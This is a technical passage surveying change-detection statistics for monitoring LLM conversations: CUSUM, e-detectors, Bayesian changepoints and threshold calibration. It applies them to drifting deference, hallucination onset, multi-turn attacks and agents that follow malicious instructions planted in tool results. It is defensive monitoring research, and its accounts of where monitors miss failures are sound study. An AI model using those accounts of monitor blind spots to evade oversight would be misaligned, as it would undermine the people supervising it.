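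Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with W₀ = 0.

This is 3 times the CUSUM used earlier with an allowance of 1.5 points. The table compares it with a running total that never restarts.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| ℓₜ | −4.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
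| Total since turn 1 | −4.5 | −6.0 | −10.5 | −18.0 | −19.5 | −27.0 | −22.5 | −21.0 | −13.5 | −9.0 | −7.5 | 0.0 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 27.0 |

The alarm goes off at turn 8 with a threshold of ln 100 (about 4.6) and at turn 9 with a threshold of ln 1,000 (about 6.9).

CUSUM also estimates when the change happened. The last reset before the alarm was at turn 6, so the change probably began at turn 7. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies this rule to the model's uncertainty about each token to find where an adversarial suffix begins in a prompt. The paper's main version has no allowance, which can work for a short prompt. In a long conversation without an allowance, ordinary noise would eventually push the total over any threshold.

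*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) recounts the classical result that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. That result assumes known distributions and a sudden change. If deference rose gradually, by a third of a point per turn from turn 7 onward, the same CUSUM would not pass ln 100 until turn 14, ignoring noise.

### EWMA and Page-Hinkley

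An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) replaces the restarting total with an average that gradually forgets old scores:

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁.

With λ = 0.3, a score from five turns ago counts about a sixth as much as the latest one. For independent scores, the long-run standard deviation of E is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.42 here. Setting the alarm limit three of these standard deviations above the old mean of 2 gives 3.26. Starting from 2, the EWMA is 3.15 at turn 8 and 4.00 at turn 9, so it raises the alarm at turn 9, one turn later than CUSUM with the lower threshold. A smaller λ is better for detecting smaller, longer-lasting shifts.

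The *Page-Hinkley* test, in the form common in machine learning, is a CUSUM that measures each score against the average of all scores so far. The analyst doesn't need to know the old mean, but scores after the change soon pull the average toward the new mean. With the same 1.5-point allowance, the Page-Hinkley total reaches only 3.0 points by turn 12, compared with 9 for the CUSUM with a known baseline.

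Şenol tried CUSUM, EWMA, Page-Hinkley and two other detectors as early warnings of failure in the 100-turn stock-tracking dialogues. The detectors monitored six measures of reply quality, with thresholds set on dialogues that had no scheduled change. None of the measures met the test for an early warning, which was to raise an alarm before the accuracy-based alarm, across models, without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

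The choice of scores probably mattered more than the choice of detector. Logical coherence fell much less than accuracy, and the similarity between repeated replies rose. A model can lose track of the stock and still give coherent, consistent answers that are wrong. The main setup also averaged the last 20 available scores before passing them to a detector, so monitoring couldn't start until turn 20, after accuracy had collapsed.

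### Bayesian online detection

CUSUM requires the user to specify the size of change to detect. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) avoids this by giving each regime's parameters a prior distribution and tracking the *run length* r, the number of turns since the last change. For each possible run length, the method predicts the next score using only the scores in that run.

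Let π be the probability that a given run assigns to the new score, and H the *hazard*, the prior chance that a regime ends after any given turn. The run either grows,

P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁:ₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π · (1 − H),

or ends, in which case the run length returns to zero:

P(rₜ = 0, x₁:ₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π · H,

where the sum covers all previous run lengths. Dividing by the total of all these values gives the probability of each run length.

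The example uses H = 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 within regimes, and a prior for each regime's mean centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that the current regime began at turn 7 or later is 0.61 after turn 7, 0.72 after turn 8 and 0.99 after turn 9. The hidden Markov model's filter reached 0.91 after turn 7 because its mean for the high regime was set to 5 in advance.

The alarm should use the probability that the current regime began within, say, the last five turns. The probability that the run length rₜ is zero can't signal a change when the hazard is constant. Both equations contain the same predictions π, so this probability always equals H, whatever the scores. A run length of zero means that the next turn will start a new regime, and no score from that regime exists yet.

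Each turn adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones, but this isn't necessary even for a 5,000-turn conversation. Their assumption that scores within a regime are independent is a bigger problem for conversations.

Their method also treats the parameters of successive regimes as unrelated, so it can't require a new trend to start where the old one ended. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) allows only one change but lets the new regime depend on the old one. It can therefore detect the turn at which a flat series starts to slope, even on top of a regular cycle. It still assumes independent noise. To limit computation, the method merges neighboring candidate change points that imply similar parameters, which preserves an approximate probability for every turn. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose also argue that the prior should account for the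 monitoring itself. If no alarm has gone off by turn 100, a large change at turn 10 is less plausible than it was at the start.

### Evidence that allows continuous checking

An ordinary significance test controls the error rate for a single test of the data. Suppose an analyst tests after every turn, at the 5 percent level, whether the mean score so far differs from 2. If there is no change, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 25 percent after 20 turns and keeps rising toward 100 percent. Xie sees the same problem in the repeated use of language models and suggests methods that remain valid no matter when the analyst stops testing.

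An *e-process* is such a method. It is a running measure of evidence, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed. *Ville's inequality* then guarantees

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent over the entire conversation, however long it lasts and however often the analyst checks.

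The likelihood ratio is an e-process. Each turn multiplies it by f₁(x)/f₀(x), and this factor averages 1 under f₀ because the sum of f₀(x) · f₁(x)/f₀(x) over all scores is the sum of f₁(x), which is 1. The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the new regime at fair odds. If the old regime continues, the gambler can't make a profit on average, however they bet and whenever they decide to quit.

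However, this gambler bets from turn 1. In the table, the total since turn 1 falls to −27 by turn 6, leaving the gambler about two trillionths of a dollar. Six highly deferential replies only bring the total back to 0 at turn 12, so the gambler has just broken even when CUSUM stands at 27. The likelihood ratio tests whether the whole conversation came from the high regime or the low one, and at turn 12 it favors neither. After a change at turn 1,000, the gambler would typically need about another 1,000 turns to break even.

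### Combining many starting times

An *e-detector* solves this by starting a new e-process at every turn. Shin and colleagues describe two ways of combining them. One takes the largest, as CUSUM does. The other, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds them up. If every turn multiplies each active process by the same factor Lₜ, the sum is easy to update:

Mₜ = Lₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

In gambling terms, a new gambler arrives with $1 before every turn. By turn t the gamblers have brought t dollars in all, and if nothing has changed, their expected total wealth can't exceed that. The alarm goes off when their total wealth reaches A. On average, the total at that moment can't exceed the average number of turns played. This proves, without simulation, that the average number of turns before a false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), is at least A.

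In the example, the sum is 90 at turn 7, 408 at turn 8 and about 740,000 at turn 9. A threshold of 100 raises an alarm at turn 8, and a threshold of 1,000 raises one at turn 9, the same as CUSUM. The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm later.

An ARL guarantee is weaker than Ville's. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026), it limits the chance of a false alarm within m turns to m/A. With A = 100, the limit is 12 percent for a 12-turn conversation, but it reaches 100 percent at 100 turns and is useless from then on.

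The analyst can restore the stronger guarantee by giving each starting turn a smaller stake, so that the stakes total at most $1. For example, the gambler who starts at turn s could bring 1/[s(s + 1)] dollars. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 percent, but late changes take longer to detect. The stake for turn 7 is 1/56 of a dollar, which delays the alarm in the example from turn 8 to turn 9. The stake for turn 1,000 is about one millionth of a dollar, so detecting a change that starts there takes an extra 13.8 units of evidence, or about three more turns at the example's average of 4.5 units per turn.

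### Unknown baselines and dependent turns

These guarantees hold if the factor Lₜ averages at most 1 before the change, given everything that came earlier. The analyst doesn't need to know the full distribution of scores for this. If normal scores lie between 0 and 10 and have a mean of at most 2, the factor can be

Lₜ = 1 + 0.4(xₜ − 2).

With this factor, the sum passes 100 at turn 10 of the example, two turns later than with the normal distribution. Shin and colleagues applied the same general approach to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and chose a threshold that guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team.

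Shin and colleagues' ARL guarantee doesn't require independent observations, but autocorrelation can still break it, because the expected score has to stay at or below 2 after any possible history. If deference has a long-run mean of 2 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the expected score after a 4 is 3. The average factor at the next turn is then 1.4, so the gambler has a 40 percent edge even though nothing has changed.

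One solution is to replace the 2 with the expected score given the previous scores, calculated with an autoregressive model like the one Fan and colleagues use. The guarantee then depends on that model being right. Another solution is to replace the 2 with the highest expected score that normal behavior can produce, which is safer but slows detection. For yes-or-no scores, Saha and Ramdas construct a detector for changes in a two-state Markov chain, which allows for the kind of persistence that Simhi and colleagues measured in refusals.

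Saha and Ramdas mainly address the case where the analyst doesn't know the baseline at all. Their detector calculates a sum of e-processes for each possible baseline and uses the smallest sum. An alarm means that no constant baseline explains the scores well, which is hard to establish in a short chat. With their formula for roughly normal scores and its tuning constant set to 1, the smallest sum at turn 12 of the example is only about 17, for a baseline mean just above 4. The detector would need more turns to reach 100. It also can't detect a change at the start, since a conversation that was deferential throughout has a constant baseline.

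### Learned scores and the onset of hallucination

The analyst usually has to estimate both distributions from labeled examples. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how much this can worsen detection of changes within a single reply. The data were 2,700 generated texts, and human annotators had marked at least one passage as hallucinated in 943 of them. The change point was the first hallucinated token, and a detector could use 33 measurements of each token up to the current one.

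A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for the 33 measurements took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. Itkin also trained a recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a summary of what it has read, to estimate the probability p̂ₜ that a token is hallucinated. The log-odds of p̂ₜ then replace the log-likelihood ratio:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + logit p̂ₜ − k),

where k is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful and hallucinated tokens. Itkin calls this a *learned CUSUM*. With each threshold set to give one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the results were:

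| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, probability alone | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The network looks nearly three times as fast as the linear detector, but each detector's delay is averaged only over the onsets it caught. The fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, and it may have caught mainly the easy ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The paper states that every detector caught under a third of onsets, but its results show 40 percent for the nonlinear detector.

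The allowed false-alarm rate was also high. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a typical text without hallucinations would set off about one false alarm. The recurrent CUSUM caught more onsets with a stricter threshold, 32 percent at one false alarm per 200 tokens compared with 19 percent at one per 50, presumably because fewer false alarms came before the hallucination began.

Most of the 19-token reduction in delay over the linear detector came from better scores. Switching to a nonlinear score saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM saved another 4.5. The network's use of context accounted for the remaining 1.9, which could be chance. Analysts who have a good judge but no neural network may therefore get most of the benefit by running a simple CUSUM on the judge's scores. Even the best delay was far above the theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens, and adding more measurements or changing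 the training objective didn't reduce it.

The network's scores were also strongly autocorrelated (0.94 between neighboring tokens) because each score depends on earlier tokens. Itkin therefore measured the false-alarm rate on faithful text instead of using the formula for independent scores.

### Monitoring whole trajectories

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) tests whether an AI agent's sequence of actions (its trajectory) will end in failure. A separate model, the verifier, scores every step. A logistic regression for each step, fitted to past trajectories with known outcomes, estimates how much more probable the scores so far are in failed trajectories than in successful ones.

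If this ratio were exact, it would be an e-process and Ville's threshold would apply. Ville's guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated, so E-valuator sets its threshold using a separate calibration set of successful trajectories. It records the highest ratio each trajectory reached and picks a threshold that few exceeded, with a margin for the limited sample. Each trajectory counts as one observation, so the steps within it can depend on one another in any way. The calibrated threshold's guarantee requires new trajectories to resemble those in the calibration set.

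Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six datasets of math problems and other questions. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 percent.

| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
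| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the rules that stayed within the false-alarm limit. But the calibrated verifier score raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, so the comparison exaggerates the value of the ratio. And a chatbot that interrupted 31 percent of normal conversations would be unusable.

E-valuator compares two kinds of whole trajectory, as the likelihood ratio from turn 1 does. It could still detect late failures if the failed trajectories in its training data went wrong at many different steps. The true ratio would then average over those starting times, much as an e-detector with small stakes does. A logistic regression on the raw scores is probably too simple to learn this ratio from a few hundred examples.

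*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of E-valuator with a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a fixed, calibrated threshold. The comparison used math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, single exchanges with harmful content, and multi-turn conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave.

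The simple rule caught more harmful replies than any other method in the single exchanges, while the calibrated E-valuator caught more of the successful attacks in the multi-turn conversations. The version of E-valuator that used Ville's threshold exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5 or 10 percent. These were the strictest limits in that test and the most relevant in practice.

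The simple rule also raised its alarms earlier, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster than a calibrated threshold. Differences in how speed was measured may explain part of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult cases can look faster. They also measure time from the start of the sequence. Each multi-turn conversation was labeled only for whether the attack succeeded, so nobody knows at which turn it succeeded or how long afterward the alarm came.

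Accumulating evidence may have helped so little because of how the safety scores were computed. In the multi-turn test, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, computed each score from the conversation up to the current turn. One score could therefore reflect several worrying turns, and adding up such scores counts some evidence twice. A CUSUM should help more when each turn is scored on its own.

Score quality made a large difference here too. On Mistral's math solutions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of around 30 percent, monitors using a dedicated verifier caught more than 90 percent of wrong answers, while those using the model's own token probabilities caught about 50 percent.

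### Betting on an unknown change

All these monitors require the analyst to decide in advance which behavior to score. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor work out what has changed as it goes along. Before each new text arrives, it uses the earlier ones to choose a scoring rule f̂ₜ that should give higher values after the suspected change. The new text then earns the return

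rₜ = f̂ₜ(Xₜ) − (average of f̂ₜ over a calibration set of normal texts),

and the e-detector becomes Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor can change the rule as often as it likes, because it commits to each one before seeing the text that determines the return.

The ARL guarantee would be exact if the analyst knew the true average for normal texts. With a finite calibration set it is approximate, and the proof covers only the limit as the set grows. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 30 normal texts were enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate.

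In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. One monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, and soon found questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. Only a monitor built from the true difference between the two sets of reviews was faster, and only slightly. A fixed monitor was slow even when given a written description of the right topic, because distance from that description in embedding space measured the change poorly.

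Another test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before and after a known model update. Embedding-based monitors did better than the question-based one, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful. The questions showed, for example, that clinicians had to restructure drafts or remove irrelevant content less often, which matched what rheumatologists reported.

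This is a promising way to find unexpected changes between model versions, but the method assumes that the texts are independent, which is nearly true of successive conversations with different users but not of successive turns in one conversation. If it monitored an ordinary chat turn by turn, it would probably learn to bet on the new topic whenever the user changed the subject.

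## Setting the alarm threshold

On the example series, CUSUM raises the alarm at turn 8 with a threshold of ln 100 and at turn 9 with a threshold of ln 1,000. To choose between them, the analyst has to know how often each would trigger an alarm in conversations where nothing changes, how common real changes are, and how serious a late or false alarm would be.

### False alarms per turn and per conversation

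Suppose a monitor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at every turn, independent of the other turns. If p is this per-turn rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each turn has a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 40 turns. Its average run length (ARL) is 1 divided by the per-turn rate, or 100 turns. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent of 40-turn conversations requires a per-turn rate of 0.13 percent, or an ARL of about 780 turns. The table shows the chance of a false alarm for conversations of different lengths.

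| ARL | 12 turns | 40 turns | 100 turns | 5,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.4% | 33.1% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 39.3% |

A few very long runs pull up the average run length (ARL), so most first false alarms come before the ARL. With an ARL of 100, half of them come by turn 69.

CUSUM carries its total over from turn to turn, so its false alarms aren't independent. But *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm is still approximately exponential when the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm within n turns is then about 1 − exp(−n/ARL). It is lower than that in the first few turns, because the total starts at zero and takes time to reach the threshold.

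*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this conversion to heart attack patients. With an ARL of 180 measurements, 28 percent of unchanging series should give an alarm within 60 measurements, but 39 percent of survivors' series did. With an ARL of about 1,203, the expected rate was 5 percent and the survivors' rate was 23 percent. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though less than those of patients who died. A poor model of normal readings could also have contributed to the extra alarms. The same ambiguity arises in chat monitoring, because a conversation that ended harmlessly may still contain a real change in behavior.

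Dependence between turns can raise or lower the false alarm rate per conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that this rate always lies between p and np, where p is the false alarm rate per turn and n is the number of turns. For 40 turns at 1 percent each, the rate is 1 percent if the false alarms all fall in the same 1 percent of conversations, and 40 percent if no conversation has more than one.

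Dependence also weakens guarantees about the ARL. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) studies a monitor that calculates a p-value at every turn and raises an alarm when it is at most α. If every p-value is valid whatever happened earlier, the ARL is at least 1/α. If each is valid only on its own, the guaranteed minimum is (1 + 1/α)/2. With α at 1 percent, the guaranteed ARL falls from 100 turns to 50.5.

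### The price in delay

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the tradeoff with a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

There is a theoretical limit to how good this tradeoff can be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces it to a theorem he published in 1971. As the ARL grows, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least approximately

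ln(ARL) / I,

where I is the information per turn, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio of a score from the new regime. For normal scores whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, I = d²/2. A shift of one standard deviation supplies 0.5 units per turn, so an ARL of 100 implies a delay of about 4.6/0.5, or nine turns. An ARL of 1,000 implies about 14. The 3-point step in the example supplies 4.5 units per turn, which is why one or two turns are enough to detect it.

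More accurate scores therefore shorten the detection delay much more than a slightly lower threshold does. If judge errors make up half the variance, removing them halves the delay. Lowering the threshold enough to cut the ARL from 1,000 to 100 shortens the delay by only a third.

The formula is only a guide in short conversations, because it describes what happens as the ARL becomes very large. At an ARL of 100, it doesn't give a true minimum. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation has an ARL of 100 with a threshold of about 2.8, and raises the alarm on about the sixth turn of the new regime. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives ln(ARL) as a threshold that guarantees the desired ARL, but this is higher than necessary. With a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, the ARL is around 630 and the alarm takes nine or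 ten turns.

Even a six-turn delay may be too long. If the change comes at turn 7 of 12, the conversation may well end before the alarm. The calculation also assumes that scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. If either assumption fails, the delay is usually longer.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, replace the ARL and the average delay with two quantities that suit conversations better. One is the chance of any false alarm before the conversation ends. The other is the *latency*, a number of turns that the delay exceeds only with some small probability, such as 5 percent. With a constant threshold, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100 percent as a conversation gets longer, so they let the CUSUM threshold rise with the turn number n:

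bₙ = ln[ζ(r) nʳ / α], with r > 1,

where ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + …. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below α for a conversation of any length, and the analyst doesn't need to know the length in advance.

With r = 2 and α = 0.05, the threshold in the example is 7.7 at turn 8 and 7.9 at turn 9. The CUSUM is 6.0 at turn 8 and 13.5 at turn 9, so the alarm comes at turn 9. By turn 5,000 the threshold is 20.5. At that point, detecting a step as large as the example's would take about three more turns than at turn 9, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take about 25 more.

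### When most alarms are false

When few conversations change, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 conversations change, and the monitor catches 80 percent of those but also goes off in 5 percent of the others. It catches 80 of the 100 changed conversations and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 unchanged ones. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, it could go off in only 0.8 percent of unchanged conversations.

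*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a detector of multi-turn attacks on 10,654 conversations, of which 588 (5.5 percent) were attacks. The detector caught 90.8 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms in 1.2 percent of the other conversations, so 81.5 percent of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates, that share would fall to 43 percent if 1 percent of conversations were attacks, and to 7 percent if 0.1 percent were. The false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do, so a service popular for role-play would probably have more of them.

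False-alarm rates from a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary traffic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe conversations in a benchmark, then applied the detectors to about 1,000 ordinary chats. One detector went off in 11.6 percent of them, or in 20 percent when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Another never went off, but mainly because its threshold was so high that long harmless chats scored below it.

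Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. Suppose a higher threshold would reduce false alarms to 1 percent of unchanged conversations but catch only 60 percent of the changes. It would prevent 396 false alarms but miss 20 more changes. The lower threshold is then better only if a missed change does more harm than about 20 false alarms. That is plausible if an alarm only sends the transcript to a second judge, and much less so if it interrupts the user. A service could use the lower threshold to send transcripts to the second judge and the higher one to interrupt the user.

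For live monitoring, Halme and Koivunen describe an older criterion, due to Albert Shiryaev, that gives delay an explicit price:

P(false alarm) + λ × (average delay).

The larger λ is, the more each turn of delay counts relative to a false alarm. If the chance that a change occurs is the same at every turn, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that a change has already happened crosses a threshold.

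That probability depends on how common changes are. If each turn of the example has a 1 percent chance of starting the new regime, the probability of a change is 0.48 after turn 7, 0.81 after turn 8 and above 0.999 after turn 9. The earlier hidden Markov model used a 10 percent chance of switching, and the probability was already 0.91 after turn 7. For the same scores, a threshold of 0.8 therefore gives an alarm at turn 8 with the 1 percent chance and at turn 7 with the 10 percent chance.

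Treating each turn of delay as equally harmful may be wrong for conversations like Brooks's, where each new reassurance built on earlier ones. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM for harm that grows by a factor β every turn. It adds ln β to the evidence at each turn, which makes the total climb faster, so the threshold has to rise too to keep the ARL the same.

### Watching several scores at once

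If an analyst monitors ten behaviors, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent if the scores are independent, and at most 50 percent however they are related. Limiting each behavior to a 0.5 percent chance keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent. The same problem arises when an analyst runs several detectors or thresholds on one score and acts on whichever goes off first.

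With CUSUM, correcting for ten scores means raising each threshold by about ln 10, or 2.3 units. This adds roughly five turns to the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation, but only half a turn for the step in the example.

If several behaviors change together, combining their evidence works better than waiting for one of them to cross its threshold. Suppose praise, agreement and failure to object all shift by half a standard deviation at the same turn. Each supplies 0.125 units of information per turn, but together they supply 0.375 if their noise is independent, which cuts the detection delay to about a third. A single judge scoring all three will probably make related errors, so the real gain will be smaller.

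Halme and Koivunen discuss a simple way to do this, which is to add up the separate CUSUMs and set one threshold for the sum. It also works when the behaviors change at slightly different turns. In their simulations with 100 data streams, methods designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when only one stream changed, but lost their advantage as more did. The best method therefore depends on whether the analyst expects only flattery to rise or expects a general loss of independence.

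It is more expensive not to know how much each score will shift. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound in which the evidence needed grows from ln(ARL) to about

ln(ARL) + (K/2) ln ln(ARL)

for K scores. With ten scores and an ARL of 1,000, the extra term is 9.7 units, more than the 6.9 needed for a known change. This bound is also asymptotic, but it is a good reason to monitor a few well-chosen behaviors instead of everything a judge can score.

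### Calibrating the threshold

Formulas for false alarms depend on assumptions that conversations rarely meet, so the analyst should normally set the threshold by trying it on data without changes. Such data can be simulated, as in the parametric bootstrap described earlier. The analyst generates series from a model of normal scores, then raises the threshold until few enough of them trigger an alarm. Halme and Koivunen did this with 1,000 to 5,000 simulated runs. Nguyen and Wang point out that the result holds only for the simulated process.

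Held-out conversations avoid the need for a model. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, compares three ways of using them, which translate easily to chats:

- *Fixed-time calibration* sets the threshold from the scores at one chosen turn. It is valid only if the monitor looks once.
- *Bonferroni calibration* sets a separate threshold for each of T turns, allowing a false-alarm rate of α/T at each.
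- *Maximum calibration*, which E-valuator also uses, sets one threshold that the peak of the monitoring statistic exceeds in few quiet conversations.

Maximum calibration is usually the best choice for chats. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms over 40 turns, it needs at least 19 quiet conversations to set a finite threshold, while the Bonferroni method needs at least 799.

Longer conversations give normal scores more chances to cross the threshold. A threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms over 12 turns would give about 16 percent over 40, so the calibration conversations should be about as long as the live ones. If normal scores also change with turn number, the threshold can change with them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots, using successful runs to set a limit for each step while controlling false alarms over the whole run. It extends shorter runs by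 repeating their last score, which would be risky for chats because the repeated scores lack the variation of real turns.

The number of quiet conversations limits what the analyst can promise. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets from one that holds for the actual set with, say, 95 percent confidence. If f is the share of n quiet conversations that would give an alarm, the average guarantee requires

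[n/(n + 1)] f + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Even with no alarms, n must be at least 1/α − 1. For the stronger guarantee, Gao gives a minimum n of ln δ / ln(1 − α), where δ is the allowed chance that the threshold is too low.

| False-alarm limit per conversation | Quiet conversations needed, on average | Quiet conversations needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

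At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to equal the highest peak in the set, so one odd conversation can make the monitor almost useless. Larger sets allow a lower threshold.

When one estimated threshold is reused at every turn, the ARL can no longer be calculated from the per-turn rate alone. According to *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025), false alarms at different turns become dependent even if the scores are independent, because a threshold that is too low at one turn is too low at all of them. Suppose the threshold is the highest of 100 normal scores. The chance of a false alarm at the first turn is 1 in 101. The chance of at least one over 40 turns is 40 in 140, or 29 percent, compared with 33 percent if false alarms were independent. But the ARL, averaged over all possible calibration samples, is infinite because the threshold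 is occasionally so high that alarms almost never happen, so the per-conversation rate is a safer target here.

More calibration data doesn't help if live conversations differ from the ones used for calibration. Gao monitored an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-7B as it read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. The monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. Gao gave the agent ten attempts at each case and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor. A random unsafe attempt scored higher than a random safe one 92 percent of the time. But thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 percent on new cases, and at the threshold meant for 5 percent, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

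Gao calls this test insufficient because it had fewer than the planned minimum of 40 unsafe cases. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent quiet cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10 percent limit. Gao set no threshold for that test, which was more honest than setting one so high that the monitor could never go off and then reporting zero false alarms.

### A test on 100-turn dialogues

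Şenol's November 2026 study shows how these problems combine in long conversations. Its 100-turn dialogues covered budgets, laboratory procedures and project schedules, as well as the stock-tracking questions mentioned earlier. A program calculated the right answer at every turn. Şenol adjusted the difficulty separately for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and gave each model 30 dialogues, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which it changed on a schedule.

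Each dialogue ran in two versions, one where the model saw the full conversation history and one where it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state, written by the program. With the full history, accuracy collapsed to about 10 percent after turn 20, as described earlier. With the summary, it averaged 65 to 71 percent over turns 21 to 100. Accuracy also collapsed in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so question difficulty doesn't explain the collapse. But the summary version removed the earlier replies, shortened the context and supplied the correct state all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

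The table compares GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with three measures that a live service could compute without the right answers. All figures are averages with the full history.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (agreement among repeated answers) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Logical coherence (lack of contradictions between reasoning steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
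| Stability (similarity of repeated explanations) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell mostly after accuracy had collapsed, which was too late for an early warning. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for consistency and stability, so the results for these two measures may not hold for the other models.

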